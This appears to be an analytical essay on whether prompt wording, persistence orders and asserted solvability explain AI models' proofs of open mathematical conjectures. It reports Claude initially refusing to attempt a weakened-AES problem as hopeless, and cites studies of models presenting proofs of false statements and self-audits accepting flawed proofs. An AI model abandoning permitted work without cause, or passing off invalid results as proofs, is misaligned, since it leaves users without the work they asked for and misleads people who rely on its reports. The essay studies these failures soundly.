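| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
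| Conjectures attempted | 200 | 118 | 92 |
| Proposed resolutions | 82 | 26 | 17 |
| Share of attempts | 41% | 22% | 18% |
| Web search | Yes | No | No |
| Source material | Full paper | Extracts | Extracts |
| Earlier attempts supplied | None | First | First and second |
| Order not to stop | No | Yes | Yes |

The 26 resolutions in the second pass came after a firmer prompt, but the prompt was only one of several changes. The second pass used Sol Pro, which does more computation per request than plain Sol. It also had notes from the first attempt and could not spend effort on searching. Any of these changes could have produced new resolutions. So could luck, since a second run of the first prompt would probably have resolved some of the 118 remaining conjectures. Jenne and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of wording and made no comparison that would isolate it.

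The third pass suggests that changes other than the prompt mattered. It used almost the same prompt as the second, but with a stronger model and more notes, and produced 17 more resolutions. Seven of its 11 proofs built on the earlier attempts, a kind of persistence that the researchers made possible by passing the notes along.

Nobody has confirmed most of these resolutions. A new copy of the model that wrote each one reviewed it, and 84% passed. Some of the counterexamples seem to exploit the accidental omission of a condition from the conjecture. If the instruction not to stop made models more willing to propose weak answers, counting proposals would overstate its usefulness.

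### Anthropic's messages to Claude

The clearest case of a model giving up on a problem it could solve comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the variant studied, the full cipher scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure it is.

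At first, Claude would not engage with the problem. It wrote that AES was "just genuinely hard" and that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". An Anthropic researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and need a lot of prompting. In response, Claude rewrote the program that directed its work, adding an instruction to look for genuinely new ideas. It then found some that helped against six rounds of AES.

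The researcher next proposed seven rounds and sent only three more substantive messages as the work went on:

- A few hours in, Claude was still looking for simple attacks. The researcher wrote that the aim was to find new ones, and that the model was highly intelligent, like a "good top researcher".
- The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher. The researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing.
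- That night, the researcher wrote that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and asked for proper research.

Three days later, Claude found the central idea, a way to avoid one of the guesses that earlier attacks required. After several more days of refinement, the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The effort produced a billion tokens of output and cost roughly $100,000.

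The phrase "keep looking" is Goedecke's paraphrase, not a quotation from the messages. Goedecke also left out the first of the three messages' compliment to the model, so the effects of praise and persistence can't be separated in this case. Anthropic describes the last message as "words of encouragement", but it contains no praise and only sets a higher standard for the result.

*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks that the human operator said nothing particularly helpful, "just 'keep trying.'" That is fair about the cryptography, because none of the published messages contains a technical hint. But the researcher also chose the seven-round version and twice stopped Claude from settling for an easier goal. If the researcher had only told Claude to continue, it could have spent three days on a different cipher.

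Claude later succeeded, so it was wrong to judge the problem hopeless at first. That makes this case much better evidence of premature abandonment than a refusal alone would be. The evidence that the messages stopped Claude from giving up is weaker, because its instructions to itself, its target and the amount of computation all changed after the first message, and Anthropic reports no run that continued for as long without the messages. Still, the work would have ended with Claude's first answer if nobody had rejected it.

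The same model behaved differently on HAWK, a newer and less famous digital signature system. Claude worked on it for about 60 hours, and the human operator mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Anthropic mentions no initial refusal. The two projects had different researchers and setups, but the contrast fits the idea that models give up because of a problem's reputation rather than a general lack of persistence.

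Something like premature abandonment happened in the HAWK project. Two copies of Claude investigated the idea that eventually worked, and one of them rejected it as infeasible. The other corrected this mistake without any order from a person by finding a way to use the idea, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

### OpenAI's advice on persistence

OpenAI's advice to developers is nearly the opposite of that in Howlett's article. *Using GPT-5.6* describes the model as "proactive and persistent" on tasks with many steps, and focuses more on limiting this behavior than on encouraging it. The guide advises developers to specify which actions the model may take without asking, and to make the model stop before any that are destructive, costly or beyond the task.

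In the guide, effort is mainly a setting. Developers choose one of six levels, from none to max, and can separately turn on pro mode, in which the model does more work before answering. In pro mode, they do not need to ask the model to "think harder."

OpenAI also recommends stating each instruction only once. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%. The cycle double cover prompt does not follow this advice, since it forbids returning without a proof in several ways. Perhaps whoever wrote it found that one sentence wasn't enough for a famous conjecture, or perhaps nobody tried a shorter version. OpenAI's guide suggests checking with an ablation, which means removing one group of instructions at a time and repeating the same tests.

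If GPT-5.6 is as persistent as the guide implies, many of the orders in the prompt may have been redundant. The same would be true if patience were the natural trait that Bloom described. But the guide is mainly about everyday work such as coding. Claude worked on HAWK for a long time but still refused to work on AES, so persistence on ordinary tasks may not carry over to a problem known for its difficulty.

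### The costs of persistence

The main drawback is wasted computation. In the tests on Erdős's conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within the standard budget, and the other 66 attempts ran to the spending limit without a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave it more attempts and larger budgets, which raised the total to five. One of the three new results disproved a conjecture from 1931, so the extra effort had some value. But the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them went to 56 conjectures that the model never solved.

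Persistence can also keep a model working on the wrong idea. In the ProofCouncil system, one model writes a proof, another criticizes it, and a program repeats the cycle until the critic accepts the proof or the system reaches a limit. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) found that the system often spent round after round trying to patch one flaw without getting closer to a complete proof. This finding comes from GPT-5.5 Pro's reading of the logs, which they advise treating with caution. The same reading suggested that some problems needed several rounds of criticism before the system solved them.

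*QED* describes the opposite problem, in which models dropped their plans too early. An instruction to "keep going" could make either problem worse, because it doesn't specify whether to repair the current argument or start another. OpenAI's prompt was more useful here because it included a rule about blocked routes.

Schmitt and colleagues compared ProofCouncil with a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro on nine unpublished research problems. ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 per problem attempted, and the single request solved four at about $12. Each of the two extra solutions therefore cost about $1,500. That may be a good price for a theorem, but the single request solved two-thirds as many problems for much less. Schmitt and colleagues suggest better stopping rules as one way to save money.

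OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In mathematics, a longer run also gives a flawed proof more chances to pass the checks. On one ProofCouncil problem, the critic that had followed the whole discussion accepted an incomplete proof in seven rounds. Each time, a new critic that had not seen the discussion rejected it.

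A checker can also reject a correct proof. On another problem, ProofCouncil's critic rejected every version of the proof, although human referees later judged the final one correct apart from minor revisions. A model that may return an answer only when its checker accepts the proof could keep working long after it has found a correct one.

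## Telling the model that a proof exists

OpenAI's prompt told the model to keep working and, separately, to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists. The assumption gave the model a reason to think the work would succeed, which an order to keep working does not. Unlike praise, the assumption could help even a solver with no confidence decide where to look and when to stop.

### When stopping is reasonable

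A solver who assumes that a proof exists can skip the search for a counterexample and put all their effort into the proof. After five failed approaches, a solver would ordinarily have some reason to suspect that no proof exists, but one who assumes there is a proof will treat the failures as evidence against only those five approaches.

A small calculation shows how much telling a solver that a proof exists can matter. Suppose a solver puts the chance that a proof is within reach at 2%, and stops once that chance drops below 1%. If a proof is within reach, each round of work has a 20% chance of finding it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the chance that a proof is within reach after n failed rounds is 0.02 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.02 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.98).

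| Failed rounds | Belief that a proof is within reach | Chance of having found a reachable proof by then |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.61% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.29% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.03% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.83% | 59% |

The solver stops after four failed rounds, which is sensible on the evidence but misses 41% of the proofs within reach. A solver who is certain that a proof is within reach has no reason to stop there, because failed rounds can't lower a belief of 100%. After 20 rounds, this solver would have found about 99% of the proofs within reach. It also doesn't have to look for counterexamples. If it spent half of each round on that search, it would need eight rounds instead of four to find 59% of them.

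OpenAI's wording gives a weaker assurance than the one in the example, because a proof can exist and still be a thousand pages long or need a theory that nobody has invented. But even a weaker assurance has a large effect. If learning that a proof exists raised the solver's estimate of the chance that one is within reach from 2% to only 10%, the solver would go on for 11 rounds and, when a proof is within reach, find it 91% of the time.

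But somebody has to know that the assumption is true. If the original 2% was accurate, a proof is out of reach on 98 of every 100 problems. A solver who assumed that a proof was within reach on all 100 would solve about 2.0 of them on average instead of 1.2, and would spend up to 16 extra rounds on nearly every one. An instruction to work for 20 rounds would give the same result. So an assumption that OpenAI made without evidence affects stopping in the same way as an instruction to persist, although it also rules out the search for counterexamples.

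The calculation describes how a careful reasoner would decide when to stop, and nobody has shown that language models decide this way. But they do seem to respond to being told that success is possible. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, Georgiev and colleagues found that telling the model that better constructions were possible made a large difference.

### The value of knowing the direction

Timothy Gowers, who runs a research group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, has suggested a way to measure hints like this one. He was one of nine mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's disproof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). He proposes, roughly, that the difficulty of a proof is the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The hints come from an imaginary book in which the most useful ones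 have the shortest codes. "Look for a counterexample" might be 0 and "look for a proof" might be 1, so either would add one bit to the list's length.

Gowers argues that a one-bit hint about whether to prove or disprove a conjecture is worth more than one bit when it is surprising. He had thought a little about the unit distance problem himself, and "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it." An expert who would have divided the work evenly between proving and disproving saves only half the effort.

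Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. If a solver is 95% sure that a conjecture is true, learning that it is false provides 4.3 bits of information, while learning that it is true provides less than a tenth of a bit. So the same kind of statement can be a major hint for one problem and nearly redundant for another.

If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was already inclined to treat the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture as true, telling it to assume a proof existed would have had little effect on whether it tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. Most of any benefit would then have come from the instruction's effect on when the model stopped searching for a proof.

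### Reproducing the unit distance result

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős, who posed it in 1946, got slightly more than n pairs by arranging the points in a square grid, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved this. The model replaced the grid with points taken from larger and larger number systems, and showed that the number of pairs can grow as n to a fixed power barely above 1. The conjecture ruled out any fixed power above 1.

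Thomas Bloom wrote in the *Remarks* that Erdős had always believed the conjecture, so most people who worked on it had probably tried to prove it. A hint that it was false would therefore have been valuable.

Someone soon gave a model that hint. The mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, to reproduce the result, and Gowers passed on the news. The writer Erik Hoel read the whole transcript and described it in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* By Hoel's account, the model received only three kinds of help:

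- a statement that a disproof was already known
- a request to generate a few profound ideas
- a request to expand on one of those ideas

Telling the model that a proof exists tells it that the problem can be solved, and also that it should look for a proof rather than a counterexample. Choosing which idea to pursue may also be a hint, because a mathematician who picks the right idea out of four has supplied two bits of information. Hoel answers that a user could automate this step by telling the model to pursue each idea to the end.

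We can judge how much of the work was left from Gowers's own list of hints for the problem. His first hint to an expert would be "look for a counterexample", and his second would be to generalize the best known construction. Will Sawin, another contributor to the *Remarks*, suggested a third hint about which sequence of number systems to try, and thought that even this would probably leave more than an exercise. By Hoel's description, the model got the first hint and had to supply the others itself. Hoel acknowledges that "we don't know everything about Xiao Ma's result." The main doubt is whether the model worked these out itself, because he doesn't say whether it could search the web, where it might have found OpenAI's proof.

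Hoel compares the hint to the magic feather in Disney's *Dumbo*, which the young elephant thinks he needs to fly until he discovers that he could fly all along. Hoel suggests that, on the most sceptical reading, the only difference between OpenAI's expensive new model and the public one was that the new model didn't need to be told that the problem had been solved. He doesn't insist on this reading, and his main complaint is that OpenAI had not checked whether its earlier models could find the same disproof. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model matters because it makes such discoveries easier.

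Hoel and Brown could both be right. A model that finds a disproof without help is more useful than an older model that needs a hint, even if the older model could do all the mathematics. How much more useful depends on how often each succeeds, and neither Hoel nor Brown gives those figures. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) adds some support for Hoel's suspicion that existing models could already solve the problem. It describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the core of the same construction without internet access.

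The comparison with Dumbo's feather is poor in the respect that matters most for the magazine's advice. The feather only gives Dumbo confidence, whereas Ma told the model that a famous conjecture was false, when most experts had believed it. If that statement made the difference, it is evidence that giving a model information helps, but not that telling it to believe in itself does.

Even that is uncertain, because Hoel describes one successful conversation and no attempts without the hint. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro might have found the disproof if asked only for profound ideas.

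### An open problem presented as a test

A prompt can also imply that a problem has a solution. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro another of Erdős's problems and got a proof from a single prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős assigned each set a score and conjectured that, as the numbers in the sets get larger, the highest possible score falls towards one. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in 2022 but got stuck on this one.

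The prompt that Price shared began with an instruction not to search the internet. It presented the task as "a test" of how well the model could craft novel and creative proofs, requested "a full unconditional proof or disproof" without indicating which was expected, and included a warning that the argument might need creative elements. It contained no praise and no order to persist. Still, calling the problem a test suggests that an answer exists, because people seldom set test questions that nobody can answer. The ban on searching had a similar effect, since a quick search would have shown that the problem was open.

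OpenAI's later prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture has a trace of the same framing, in its odd reference to a "benchmark".

The press coverage largely missed this. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported that Price had entered the problem statement "without other information". That is accurate if it means mathematical hints, but it leaves out what the prompt implied about the task. Howlett's article in Scientific American was less accurate. It claimed that "all it took" was telling the AI not to give up, and linked the words "not to give up" to the magazine's earlier story about Price, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (Scientific American, 2026). That story doesn't quote the prompt or mention any such instruction, and the prompt contains none.

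It is hard to say whether the test framing helped. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the magazine an explanation for the success that doesn't depend on the framing. He said that people who had worked on the problem all began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. Price also told the magazine that he gave Erdős problems to the AI from time to time, so this success came from a longer series of attempts. There is no matching run in which he called the problem open.

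### When the premise is false

In both of these cases, the implied solution existed. For an open problem, nobody can promise that in advance, and assuming an affirmative proof is particularly risky. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, pointed out that the most famous problems AI had solved by early August were almost all resolved by counterexamples. He expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and solved problems are not a random sample of open ones. Still, OpenAI's assumption would have been wrong for several of the year's best-known successes.

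A model that accepts a false premise may waste its time or, worse, produce a "proof" of a false statement. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how often models do the latter, using 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A model altered each problem to make it false but plausible, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the altered versions. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof that the difference was 40, which is wrong.

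GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still tried to prove the false statement in 29% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70%. Petrov and colleagues also gave the models the original problems. This let them compare false statements according to whether the model could prove the true version. The table covers only the problems that called for a proof.

| Model | False statements "proved" | Where it had solved the original | Where it had not |
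|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 22% | 48% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43% | 35% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 42% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 57% | 71% |

For most models, the error was more common on problems beyond their ability. An open conjecture is beyond a model's ability, at least at first, so the last column is more relevant. But these are school competition problems and the models are more than a year old, so the rates are a starting point for thinking about the danger rather than estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

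The experiment resembles OpenAI's prompt in that "Show that the difference is 40" also implies that the statement is true. To see how much this mattered, Petrov and colleagues added an instruction to check whether the problem was correct before trying to solve it, roughly the opposite of the instruction in OpenAI's prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 percentage points, to about the level of the better models. A large part of its failure had therefore come from accepting the premise, and it could notice the error when asked to check.

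A false premise in the prompt doesn't always mislead a model. Kulkarni, Chakraborty and Bagga (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory*, gave ChatGPT 5.1 two problems about a way of numbering the vertices of a graph. They described both as unsolved and asked the model to "either prove or disprove" them. One was a conjecture with known counterexamples. They later told the model to "prove the main conjecture or implication", but it found a counterexample, which an expert confirmed. The other problem was open, and the model failed to solve it but didn't present its attempt as a proof.

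That is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The first prompt had allowed for a disproof, and others told the model to admit uncertainty and not to invent results. Kulkarni and colleagues had also supplied two papers on the subject. The study shows that a model can resist a mild push towards a proof, but two problems are too few to tell how often it will.

Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true could tell half of the runs to assume that a proof exists and the other half to assume that a counterexample exists. A false assumption would then affect only half of the runs. If one half reported a proof and the other a counterexample, at least one would be wrong, and the user would learn that the checking was too weak.

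### What an adversarial audit can catch

OpenAI's prompt guarded against false proofs by requiring an adversarial audit of every candidate. Tests in *BrokenMath* suggest that this kind of checking helps, but not enough to rely on. When a small Qwen model repeatedly checked and revised its own solution, the rate at which it "proved" false statements fell from 55.6% to 43.1%. For a larger Qwen model, the rate fell by 7.6 points.

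Petrov and colleagues also had each of these models write four answers and pick the best in a knockout tournament. This reduced the rate by 5 to 9 points. The reduction could have been much larger, because at least one of the four answers often avoided the error. But as judge, the model often chose a false proof over an answer that pointed out the problem.

In another experiment, they made it look as if the model had come up with the false theorem itself, then asked it for a proof. The models then "proved" false statements even more often, by up to 15.6 points. In a long search like OpenAI's, subagents regularly try to prove lemmas that they proposed themselves and that may be false.

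*QED* reports that a model that had just written a proof tended to accept it, because it was still working from its own reasoning. Checking the proof in a separate call of the same model helped, but the checker still missed subtle errors of the kind the model tended to make. OpenAI's auditors were copies of the model that wrote the proofs, so they could have missed the same kinds of errors.

Two of the errors that *QED* describes could escape an auditor who checks every step of the logic. A model may cite a theorem that doesn't exist or is weaker than the model claims. It may also change the problem without saying so, for instance by adding a condition or proving only a special case, and then correctly prove the wrong statement. The second error also appeared in *BrokenMath*. When the instruction to check the problem helped, it was mostly because models proved the true version without mentioning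 the change. OpenAI's long list of results that don't count would have made such a change easier to catch.

A well-designed audit can be strict. *QED* has separate checks for the problem statement, the citations and the reasoning. In one configuration it examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts agreed were correct. That record is impressive, but the sample is small. If 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The experts had also proposed questions they hoped to see answered, so this did not test the audit on statements known to be false.

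Using different models may help with shared blind spots. *Stellar Colosseum* reports that two models had nearly the same accuracy on one benchmark but failed on different problems. Choosing between their answers solved 213 problems, 48 more than the better model solved alone. The score used to judge the proofs would rank a correct proof above an incorrect one about 90% of the time.

Even a strict audit becomes unreliable if a model can keep submitting proofs of a false conjecture. Every such proof is wrong, so the run can end in success only if the audit accepts a wrong proof. If the audit accepts 5% of wrong proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5% after one attempt and 64% after 20.

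Requiring a proof in Lean largely removes this risk, however many times the model tries. The model could still change the problem, so a person has to read the statement in the Lean file and confirm that it matches the conjecture.

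## Other explanations of the result and how to test them

The argument that encouragement produced the proof has three premises: that OpenAI's prompt urged the model to persist, that the model would have failed without that wording, and that nothing else accounts for the success.

The first premise is true of the orders to persist but not of praise, because the prompt contained none. Nobody has tested the second premise. The third is almost certainly false, because one result can depend on several things. Scientific American's phrase "all it took" depends on the third premise, while the weaker claim that the orders mattered depends only on the second.

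### The closest thing to a rerun

Running OpenAI's prompt again without the orders to persist would test the second premise. Nobody seems to have published such a run, or even a second run of the whole prompt. The closest substitute is *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026), which adapted the prompt to an open problem in optimization within days of the prompt's release.

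The problem is how many measurements it takes to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of d variables, when each measurement gives the function's height at one point but not its slope. Engineers face this when every value comes from an expensive experiment or simulation. A method from 1996 needs about d² measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors, but nobody had ruled out a method that needs only about d. For 1,000 variables, such a method would need about a thousand measurements instead of a million.

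GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved that d² is essentially the minimum. In its proof, an adversary answers each measurement so that many functions remain possible. If the measurements stop too soon, two of the remaining functions have lowest points that are far apart, so no single answer is good enough for both. The model found a first version of the proof in 148 minutes, and Kerger verified that version in Lean. In a second session of 230 minutes, the model extended the result to methods allowed a much larger error.

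Kerger's prompt is several times as long as OpenAI's and has 26 audit checks instead of seven. It keeps the 64 agents, the register of approaches, the orders to launch new rounds and the assumption that a solution is obtainable. It contains no praise and no eight-hour demand. So a model can solve a serious open problem without that demand, although an instruction to "use the full available computation" may have had the same effect. The prompt also contains useful mathematics. Its many suggestions include both the adversary and the kind of function that the proof uses.

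Kerger said he had tried the optimization problem on each new model and that GPT-5.6 was the first to solve it. He was replying to throwaway1707, a Hacker News commenter who suspected OpenAI of training the model on a solution. With GPT-5.5 Pro, Kerger had even named the right kind of function, and most of his later messages amounted to "keep going". The model's first response took four minutes, and the session produced no proof.

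GPT-5.5's failure is some of the best evidence against the "all it took" claim, because an order to continue and a good hint together were not enough. But the GPT-5.5 prompts also lacked the long description of what counts as a solution, so both the model and the prompt changed between the failure and the success. Kerger thought both changes had helped. Running the long prompt on GPT-5.5 would have separated their effects.

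### A stronger model

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been better at mathematics than earlier models. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, provides some evidence that this can matter. OpenAI tried the first ten problems on a model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James R. Lee says that the model solved two at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training continued.

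The improvement could have come partly from prompting, because staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. It didn't come from choosing easier problems, because the problems stayed the same.

Results on integer sequences suggest that the model matters less. Adamczewski found that, with the same simple program and budget, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 solved only a few percentage points more of the 100 conjectures than the previous generation. But a model that is only slightly better on average could still solve a particular conjecture that earlier models can't.

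### Many agents and different approaches

Using 64 agents could have made persistence less necessary. If each agent had an independent 2% chance of finding a proof within an hour, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of them found a proof within that hour.

OpenAI's rules on variety could matter because copies of one model aren't independent. Suppose the model's favorite approach has a 15% chance of being workable, and an agent on a workable approach finds the proof 20% of the time. Putting all 64 agents on the favorite can't raise the chance of success above 15%. If there is instead a 60% chance that exactly one of eight approaches is workable, putting eight agents on each gives about a 50% chance of a proof.

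Those numbers are only an illustration, and the measured effect of subagents is smaller. Adamczewski gave three older models a more complex program with subagents, a persistent memory, a to-do list and a longer prompt. The models solved no more of the 100 conjectures than they had with the simple program. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which evolves a population of partial proofs, solved 9% of the full set of 492 conjectures, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% with the simple program. But AlphaProof Nexus used an older model, so its search method may still have helped.

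Adamczewski's two programs had the same spending limit, whereas 64 agents working at once use far more computation than one. Adamczewski's result therefore suggests that subagents help mainly by adding computation, but it doesn't test OpenAI's rules for keeping agents on different approaches. OpenAI recommends subagents for tasks that "divide cleanly into independent workstreams", and the early search for a proof seems to fit that description.

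### Checks for known mistakes

The people who wrote OpenAI's prompt evidently knew how models go wrong in proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the cycle double cover result, contains expert reviews of four AI systems' answers to ten new problems. The answers tended to treat routine parts in great detail and skip over the hardest step, sometimes describing it as standard. On one problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed the theorem to an earlier paper that contains no such result.

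OpenAI's rules about "routine" steps and circular arguments help to check a proof, but they could also help to find one. When an auditor rejects a bad proof and identifies the error, the agents have to go back to work, and they know what to fix. The audit can have the same effect as an order to persist, so deleting only the direct orders to persist might change very little.

Abouzaid and colleagues' test also gives an idea of how much elaborate organization adds. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a short prompt. Two university teams used mainly the same model but built harnesses, programs that organize repeated calls to a model.

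| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, short prompt | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the short prompt, at about 40 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two that the short prompt did not, but returned nothing on another because of server errors. Schmitt and colleagues left that problem out of their comparison of nine problems.

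*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right and ProofCouncil got nine. A difference of two problems could easily be luck. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. In the third, a wrong proof could lose points and a blank answer scored zero. A system built on Claude Opus 5.5 left five problems blank and got three right. Under those rules, leaving a problem blank was sometimes sensible, and a prompt that forbade the model to return without a proof would have discouraged it.

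### Two settings that tripled a score

Some changes to a model's setup have large effects that an observer could mistake for a change in ability or effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings.

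The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model had to work out each game again at every turn, with less and less of its history available. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

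Before the change, the model thought for a long time about each move and made little progress. It needed its own notes, though someone watching might have told it to try harder.

The puzzle-game scores don't show that memory settings produced the graph theory proof. OpenAI hasn't said how the ultra run stored the agents' reasoning, and puzzle games differ from proofs. The scores also don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI compared the original setup only with both changes together. Still, the 25-point gain is more than ten times what praise seems to add on short questions, so a comparison of prompts would mean little unless the settings stayed fixed.

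### Selection among attempts

OpenAI may also have tried many problems and announced the one that worked. If it gave a model 100 famous conjectures and each had an independent 2% chance of being proved, the chance of at least one proof would be 87%. Readers who saw only the successful run would naturally look for its cause in the prompt, even if the same prompt had failed on the other 99 conjectures.

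Selection can explain why OpenAI had a success to announce, but not how the model found this proof, so it is compatible with all the other explanations. A low success rate would also make the second premise hard to test. If the full prompt works 10% of the time and the orders to persist make no difference, there is still a 35% chance that ten runs without those orders would all fail.

OpenAI's later releases confirm that it has had many failures as well as successes. When OpenAI announced ten results by its Astra model in August, its own Noam Brown acknowledged trying "other major problems without success", the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In its October release, OpenAI reported solutions or progress on about 9% of the problems it had tried. Jenne and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by choosing their conjectures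 at random.

### What other prompts said

If the wording of OpenAI's July prompt were the reason it worked, other successful prompts should resemble it. Four published prompts, including the one Liam Price used in April for Erdős's problem about primitive sets, allow a rough comparison.

| Prompt | Model | Persistence instruction | Asserted solvability | Praise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
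| Primitive sets, April | GPT-5.4 Pro | No | Implied | No | Proof |
| First Proof, second batch | GPT-5.5 Pro | Yes | Implied | No | 5 of 10 passed |
| Cycle double cover, July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Yes | Yes | No | Proof |
| Convex optimization, July | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Yes | Yes | No | Proof |

None of the four prompts contained praise, and the first succeeded without an instruction to persist. But people noticed three of them because they worked. The First Proof prompt is the only one in the table whose failures we also know.

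Besides the question, that prompt has six sentences, one of which instructs the model to work very hard and not return "until a complete proof is achieved". The model still returned without an acceptable proof on half the problems. It also didn't search for longer on the problems it failed. By Abouzaid and colleagues' rounded figures, it produced about 50,000 tokens on each problem it passed and about 42,000 on each one it failed. An instruction not to return without a proof has little effect if the model accepts a bad proof as complete.

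OpenAI's February attempts are less useful for comparison. OpenAI acknowledged that people had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems and had asked for clarifications after expert feedback. Its paper has an appendix of prompt patterns and examples, but these are reconstructions meant to simulate the staff's manual interactions, so they can't establish what the model was given before each success. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI had since devised a simpler prompting strategy that needed no human help, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

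OpenAI published no prompts for the ten Astra results, as Willison complained. Levent Alpöge then tried the same ten problems with Claude Fable 5, which he had used to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Fable solved five within a day, without internet access. In messages that thezvi quotes, Alpöge described the runs as "totally autonomous" and the prompt as "generic".

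Solving those five problems therefore required neither Astra nor a prompt tailored to each problem. But a generic prompt can still include an instruction to persist, and Alpöge already knew that AI could solve the problems. Xiao Ma also knew that AI could solve the unit distance problem when reproducing that result. Thezvi argued that OpenAI should have run its own control by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same problems and a similar budget.

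The October results came mostly from a single prompt per problem, which suggests that the model seldom needed a person to tell it to keep working. But OpenAI published too few of those prompts for anyone to check whether any wording was more common when the model succeeded.

### The missing ablation

An experiment could settle most of this by independently including or omitting the praise, the instructions to persist and the claim that the problem can be solved, which gives eight versions of the prompt. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the number of agents, the rules on variety, the audit and the memory settings.

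Removing the persistence instruction means deleting both OpenAI's ban on answering that the conjecture is open and every order to continue, including the eight-hour sentence. In each version, neutral sentences of similar length should replace the deleted text to keep the prompts about the same length.

To test praise alone, "You are an excellent mathematician" is safer than "You can prove this", which also asserts that the problem is solvable. To test asserted solvability, "a complete resolution exists" is better than "a proof exists", because some of the conjectures will be false. Using several phrasings of each ingredient would reduce the risk that the result depends on a single sentence.

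Equal computation is the hardest condition to meet. Even if every run has the same compute limit, a model told to persist will probably use more of it. Telling the other models to continue whenever they stop would give them a persistence instruction too. Researchers could instead start a fresh run of the same prompt each time a model stops early, until the runs together reach the limit.

For each version, they would then record how often the first answer was a correct proof and how often any answer was correct by the time the money ran out. If the orders improve only the success rate of first answers, they work by making the model use more computation, and starting again would do just as well. If they improve both rates, long runs have some advantage over several short ones. The researchers should also record when each run stops and how much it has spent, because detecting a change in when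 runs stop may take far fewer runs than detecting a change in the number of proofs.

### How many runs

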